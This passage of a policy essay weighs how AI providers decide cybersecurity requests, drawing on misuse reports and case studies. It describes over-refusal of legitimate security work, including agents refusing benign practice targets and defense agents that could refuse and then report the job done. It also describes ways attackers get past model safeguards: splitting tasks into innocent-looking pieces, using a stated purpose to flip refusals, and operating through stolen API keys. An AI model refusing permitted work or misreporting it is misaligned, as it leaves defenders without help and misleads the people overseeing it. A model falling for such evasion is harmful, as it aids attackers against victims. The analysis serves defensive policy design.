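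Most of the other intrusions needed no new exploit, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang mainly used stolen passwords and access keys, then had AI agents search the victims' systems for data. Anthropic found that the models mostly added speed and scale, and some breaches took two to three hours.

OpenAI reached a more modest conclusion about the Russian-speaking malware developers it banned in 2025, finding no evidence that its models had given them abilities they could not have got from public sources. The two companies' findings can be reconciled because OpenAI asked whether the criminals could do something new, while Anthropic also counted doing familiar things faster and to more victims. A provider that measures uplift only by new abilities would miss most of the help that Anthropic describes.

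Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that the company believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, though an attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, including its textbook explanations and an invented severity score, but did not think its Gemini models were involved. Google warned the vendor and may have stopped a planned mass attack.

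Google also named four malware families that used AI for obfuscation. Two of them, used against Ukrainian organisations, contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code as camouflage. Google described much of this work as experimental and found that attackers most often use AI for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. By November, attackers were shifting towards autonomous operations, according to Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026).

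None of these reports gives the share of security requests that are malicious, so they provide no figure to replace the 1% in the illustration. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams and influence campaigns but no malware. The reports also include only misuse that the companies noticed.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which fits its decision to give Fable 5 a wide safety margin. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period covered. Attackers may also have preferred models with looser safeguards, or used Fable and Mythos without being detected.

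### Whether refusals burden only the honest

If an open-weight model answers a request that Claude or GPT refuses, an attacker can use the open-weight model instead, and the refusal burdens only honest people who keep using the stricter model. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued in July that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

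Strong evidence supports part of this argument. In Saebo and colleagues' test, the three open-weight models completed between 59% and 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check, more than any closed model with its safeguards on. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos at finding vulnerabilities in targeted tests, although finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

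The earlier ratio changes if blocked users can get the same help elsewhere. If nine in ten blocked attackers do, the public classifier prevents 950 malicious requests instead of 9,500, with about 52 false refusals for each one prevented. But honest users can switch too. If nine in ten of them also lose nothing, the number of harmful false refusals falls by the same proportion and the ratio returns to about five. Substitution therefore raises the ratio only if attackers can switch more easily than defenders.

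That is often plausible. Ng's team and the developer with the blocked project both finished their work on open models, but an employee may need approval to use one, and a tester's contract may limit where a client's data can go. An attacker has no such rules to follow. Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to run a large model during an emergency, but many small companies don't have either.

The main reply is that open models may not offer the same help. Attackers seem to value closed ones. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed, and several groups in Anthropic's report ran their attacks on stolen API keys. Google also found attackers building automated systems to obtain premium accounts. Wanting better models only partly explains this, because a stolen key also lets an attacker use the model at the owner's expense and hide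 behind the owner's name.

Any lead in capability is likely to shrink. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity action plan that the present lead is temporary and that advanced AI for cybersecurity will almost certainly become available worldwide. On this view, refusals give defenders time to prepare. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that defenders should use that time to put AI agents throughout their own networks. False refusals waste some of it by keeping the best models from those defenders.

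Refusals can also make an attack take more work. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so running it privately takes expensive hardware, although hosting companies rent access to such models. The black market is unreliable. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' credentials. Such obstacles hinder casual criminals more than state agencies, and deterring beginners is useful even if professionals carry on.

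Providers also have a reason to prefer that attackers use hosted models, because they can trace what attackers do there. Anthropic could close accounts, warn victims and share evidence with authorities only because the attackers had used its service. When a criminal runs a model on their own computer, nobody else gets a record of what they do with it. Stolen keys make it harder to identify the person responsible, but the provider can still see the activity.

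Refusing a request may send an attacker out of sight, which is a reason to monitor instead. Blocking an ordinary packing request prevents little because free tools already do the job, while a record of the request might later help connect an account to ransomware. The Russian group's automated rebuilding of malware is different because Claude was doing the work continuously, and every day that Anthropic watched without intervening would have given the group more undetected tools.

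## Judging a request by its context: six cases

A provider that monitors some accounts and refuses others needs to tell which requests carry an acceptable risk, and the name of the technique is little help. In its 2024 essay, Irregular advises providers to weigh how likely a request is to serve an attack, how much expertise the answer would supply, how the user has behaved before, and how current the subject is. It would let anyone have what an undergraduate course teaches, because that knowledge is easy to find elsewhere. For more advanced help, it suggests some form of verification, since most people who need expert help work for organisations that can pass a check.

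### Six signs and what it takes to fake them

A sign of honesty is useful only if honest users show it more often than attackers do. Suppose 60% of honest users who ask for obfuscation supply their own source code, but only 6% of attackers do. Supplying source code then multiplies the odds that a user is honest by ten. If attackers learn to supply code as often as honest users, it no longer changes the odds.

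| Sign | What it can show | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | What the user plans to do | One sentence |
| Material supplied | What the program does, or which system the user has in mind | Little for a target's name, more for a whole product's source code |
| Form of output | Whether the user wants to understand something or use it | Hard to fake, but a user can ask for a tool in pieces |
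| Age of the vulnerability | How many systems probably still have the flaw | Very difficult if the flaw has a public record |
| Account history | Whether the request fits the user's normal work | Months of patience, or one stolen account |
| Verification | Who the user is and what job they do | A forged document, a dishonest employee or a hijacked login |

Stated purpose is the easiest sign to fake, yet it has strongly affected whether models comply. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* reports that Irregular's researchers asked three leading models to collect files that might contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then erase the activity logs. All three refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another. The researchers therefore score only the technical content of a request and ignore its stated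 purpose. Ignoring purpose entirely goes slightly too far. An admission of bad intent is stronger evidence than a claim of good intent, because attackers have every reason to claim good intentions and honest users hardly ever announce bad ones.

Material the user supplies is better evidence because the model can examine it. If a studio uploads its game's source code, the model can see that the code draws scenery and checks licences, and doesn't encrypt other people's files. This doesn't prove ownership, since anyone can copy an open-source game. The code is also weaker evidence if the user wants a general packer, which would work on other programs, rather than obfuscation for this one game.

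In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose that when a user names a target, an agent should look at the system itself before deciding whether to help. The agent would always refuse offensive work on government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, always allow it on obvious practice targets, and judge everything else by context. Jones and colleagues concede that most cybersecurity work falls in that last group, and that an agent cannot reliably verify authorization.

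Their tests of eight models show how far agents were from working this way. Three models refused every time they were asked to test a harmless practice server with a real website's address. In a second test, built around real websites from the four protected sectors, the agent checked its surroundings and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and providers have since added stricter classifiers to newer ones. The proposal covers only web vulnerabilities. Someone who wants a program packed usually names no target, so an agent could inspect only the program.

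A user can't easily disguise the form of output they want, because an attacker who needs working code has to ask for it. An explanation of packers helps an attacker less than a finished packer does, and an agent that carries out the attack helps more than either. The Irregular researchers' five scores would rate helping with a task the same as carrying it out, so the researchers suggest adding that difference as a separate property. A user also can't change the date a known flaw was published, which a provider can look up.

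Account history takes longer to build, but criminals can steal it. Anthropic reports that a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. Professional credentials can mislead too. One extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the extortionist had broken into. Verification is the hardest sign to fake, but another group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other services and then took over their verified sessions.

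### When a harmful task arrives in pieces

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into parts that look ordinary. Irregular gives the example of a network scanner split into two halves, each a normal programming exercise. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used this method with Claude Code against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic described the parts as "small, seemingly innocent tasks" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

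Splitting a task into separate requests weakens all six signs. Each request can have a believable purpose without naming a target, involving a recent vulnerability or asking for a finished weapon. The account's history consists of these same requests, so it looks like a programmer's. Verification is weakened least because it concerns the person rather than the request, but a verified person can still split a task.

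A provider can respond by judging the whole series of requests. Irregular's researchers say that scoring single requests is necessary but not sufficient, and they expect that analyzing longer sequences would still miss some attacks split into parts. An attacker can spread the parts over several accounts or companies, so no single provider would see the whole attack.

Rules based on technique have the same problem. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score. The Chinese group received the maximum of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques as its 30. The group stood out because it had built software around the model that linked those techniques into an attack that ran largely by itself.

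### Irregular's five responses

Irregular's list includes three responses between allowing a request and refusing it: allow it and monitor, allow it after verification, or refuse it and monitor. Verification can range from a phone number to a full identity check.

Monitoring suits requests where one answer does little harm but a pattern of requests would reveal an attack. If a single answer could do serious harm but many professionals need it, verification is a better fit. A provider can also give part of an answer, such as an explanation without working code.

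### Three requests to hide a program

A game studio wants its own game obfuscated to make cheats harder to write. The context favours the studio, which can supply the source code and wants to keep out cheaters, not antivirus companies. The uplift is also small because free tools already do much of the obfuscation. A rule based only on the technique would prohibit this request, since Anthropic lists obfuscation under defense evasion, in its prohibited category.

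Anthropic's usage policy allows the work, but a literal reading of the classifier list would block it. OpenAI's rules don't address it. Verified access at either company may not give the studio an exception.

Allowing the request is appropriate as long as the model works on the game the studio supplied. A provider would have reason to start monitoring if the studio asked for something a game does not need, such as a version that a particular antivirus product fails to recognize. An honest studio normally wants antivirus products to recognize its game as harmless.

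The authorized red team's request is harder to justify. The team wants to hide a test program from a client's detection software, which is defense evasion, and a criminal could use the result. Only the client's permission makes the request acceptable, and a model cannot check the contract. Anthropic's usage policy allows the work with that permission, but Fable 5's classifiers should block it.

Verified access resolves only part of this conflict, because Anthropic does not mention evasion under Red Team Access. OpenAI's short definition of cyber abuse names no techniques, but the longer definition in the terms that organisations accept when they apply for access includes "evasion". Those terms exempt authorized security testing, including "red-team planning", as long as it does not give "actionable assistance for abuse". A plan for the test is clearly acceptable, but finished evasive code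 might not be.

In this case, a provider should allow the work after verification and then monitor it. It could also require the test program to be harmless and to run only on the client's systems during the agreed dates. A mistake could be serious, because a Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild real malware in much the same way. The proposals conflict if the client runs a hospital or a power grid. Jones and colleagues would always refuse, while Anthropic created Specialized Access for authorized tests of critical infrastructure.

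The anonymous user wants an unnamed program made invisible to antivirus and doesn't show what it does. Both the technique and the context suggest misuse. The request could be innocent, since packed software often sets off false alarms and a developer might want to stop them. But that developer has better remedies, such as signing the program or reporting the error to the antivirus company, and both leave the company free to inspect the file.

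A model can suggest those remedies and explain in general terms why antivirus products treat packed files as suspicious, but it should refuse the rest. Anthropic's classifier list prohibits the request, and its usage policy forbids the bypass unless the owner of the protected computer agrees. OpenAI's longer definition also covers evasion. The provider should keep monitoring after the refusal, because a second attempt with a new story would be informative, though an anonymous user could avoid this by opening another account.

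### Packed malware and patched flaws

An analyst who submits a packed malware sample mentions the same subjects as an attacker, so a filter that reacted to packing or malware would block both. Their requests differ in the output they seek, because the analyst wants to read hidden code rather than hide it. Anthropic accordingly lists malware reverse engineering as benign. But Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue both include malware analysis among the tasks for verified users, which suggests that ordinary safeguards still interrupt some of it.

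The provider can allow this request without knowing who the analyst is. Explaining what malware does mostly helps its victims, and delay is harmful during an attack. But a malware author could submit their own program to learn what an analyst would notice. They would probably then ask for a change to the sample so that antivirus products no longer detect it, and monitoring could catch that request. The model should refuse it even if it has just explained the same file.

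The maintainer of an open-source project asks for two proof-of-concept exploits, one for a flaw patched yesterday and one for a flaw patched five years ago. A rule that refused all exploit development, or one that allowed all proofs of concept, would treat both requests the same way. The exploit for the newer flaw is riskier because many users will not yet have installed the patch, while the older flaw survives mainly on neglected machines. Irregular's example of a reasonable policy would refuse exploits for newly published flaws and allow them for old ones.

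That policy works well for a stranger but badly for the maintainer, who needs the PoC now to check that the patch works. Maintainers can offer unusually good evidence, since a provider could ask them to confirm the request through the project's own account, which is hard for an outsider to fake. The provider should allow the first request after that confirmation. A test that triggers the error would often be enough, without code that takes control of a computer. The provider can allow the second request outright, unless the flaw affects equipment that owners rarely update, such as industrial controllers.

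Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules use a flaw's age to decide who gets a PoC. Anthropic classes "asking about historical vulnerabilities" as benign and exploit development as high-risk dual use, so a PoC for an old flaw could fall under either category. Categories also overlap in verified access. OpenAI, for example, assigns "patch validation" to Blue and "proof-of-concept exploit development" to Red, but a maintainer who writes a PoC to test a patch is doing both.

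### Copy protection on purchased software

An archivist wants copy protection (DRM) removed from a program the archive bought. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's cybersecurity rules mention DRM, so the request can't be judged by technique alone. OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse concerns the compromise of information systems, which hardly describes an archive working on its own copy. Anthropic's usage policy defers to the law, so whether the request is acceptable depends on the country, the program and the archive's legal status.

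In the United States, an exemption from section 1201 may cover the archive if the program is a game whose server has closed. The exemption does not cover supplying tools, and it is unclear whether a model that writes the bypass would be supplying one. The provider would bear that legal risk, even if the archivist's own conduct is lawful.

Verification suits this request, but the provider would need to confirm different facts than it would for a security professional, namely that the archive is a qualifying institution and that an exemption covers the program. Until then, the model can explain how such protection works in general and help the archivist find the relevant exemption or write to the publisher. Monitoring for cyberattacks would add little, because misuse would mean distributing copies outside the conversation.

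The maintainer's two requests have separate rows in the table.

| Request | Technique alone | What context adds | Published rules | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio obfuscates its own game | Refuse | Source code to inspect, little uplift | Conflict at Anthropic, silent at OpenAI | Allow |
| Red team hides a test program | Refuse | Client's permission, which a model can't check | Conflict at Anthropic, unclear at OpenAI | Allow after verification and monitor |
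| Anonymous user hides an unnamed program from antivirus | Refuse | Nothing in the user's favour | Both companies restrict it | Refuse and monitor |
| Analyst wants packed malware explained | Refuse, if the rule covers every mention of packing | The user wants to read code, not hide it | Benign at Anthropic, but also a task for verified users at both | Allow |
| Maintainer wants a PoC for yesterday's patch | Refuse | Many systems still exposed, but a strong need and a checkable role | Overlapping categories at both | Allow after verification |
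| Maintainer wants a PoC for a five-year-old patch | Refuse | Few systems still exposed | Overlapping categories at both | Allow |
| Archivist removes copy protection | No rule | The archive's status and an exemption | Anthropic defers to the law, OpenAI is silent | Allow after verification |

### Rules about techniques or rules about context

Most of these responses depend on evidence that someone might fake. A rule tied to the technique avoids that problem. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, lists the advantages of clear rules: people know in advance what to expect, violations are easier to identify, and the model is harder to manipulate. For example, pretending to run a game studio doesn't help a criminal if the classifier blocks packers for everyone.

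Defense evasion is also a good candidate for such a rule because attackers ask for help with it so often. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the banned accounts used Claude for some form of defense evasion, and 64.7% used it for obfuscation. An attacker who can disguise every other part of an operation may still need help hiding the malware. One undetected attack can also do far more damage than delays to many games.

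Askell and colleagues still generally prefer judgment. They think rules make most sense when errors would be severe, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. A request for working ransomware meets all three conditions, while a request to obfuscate a game whose source code the model can read meets them much less clearly. The document guides the model's own behaviour, so Anthropic can add stricter classifiers without contradicting it, but the studio still gets the stricter answer.

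The figures on banned accounts also describe only attackers, but a provider has to decide about everyone who asks. If 1% of all accounts belonged to attackers, and 64.7% of attackers' accounts and 5% of honest accounts asked for obfuscation, only about 12% of the accounts asking would belong to attackers. The 1% and 5% are hypothetical, and no provider has published the real shares.

Evasion also doesn't identify the most dangerous attackers. Guru and colleagues found it about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts. Lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the network, was a better marker. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic designed the score and had already banned every account in the sample, so these numbers cannot measure how well either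 technique separates attackers from honest users.

Technique-based rules also block defenders, and automation may make this worse. A person can rephrase a refused request or switch to another tool. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defense agent may be unable to do either, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished the job. Such an agent's instructions would probably say it is authorized, and in their tests of models from 2024, the models refused more often when a request included such a statement.

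Lists of techniques also go out of date. Guru and colleagues classified attacks with MITRE's public catalogue, which had no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack by itself, though this is what made the 2025 espionage campaign unusual. They expect the techniques that mark the most dangerous users today to become common. An entry can also stay on a list after the reason for it is gone. For example, a model that finds Log4Shell no longer helps an attacker. Anthropic says it may add or remove items from its prohibited list, but a studio that wants to release a game this month has to work with the current one.
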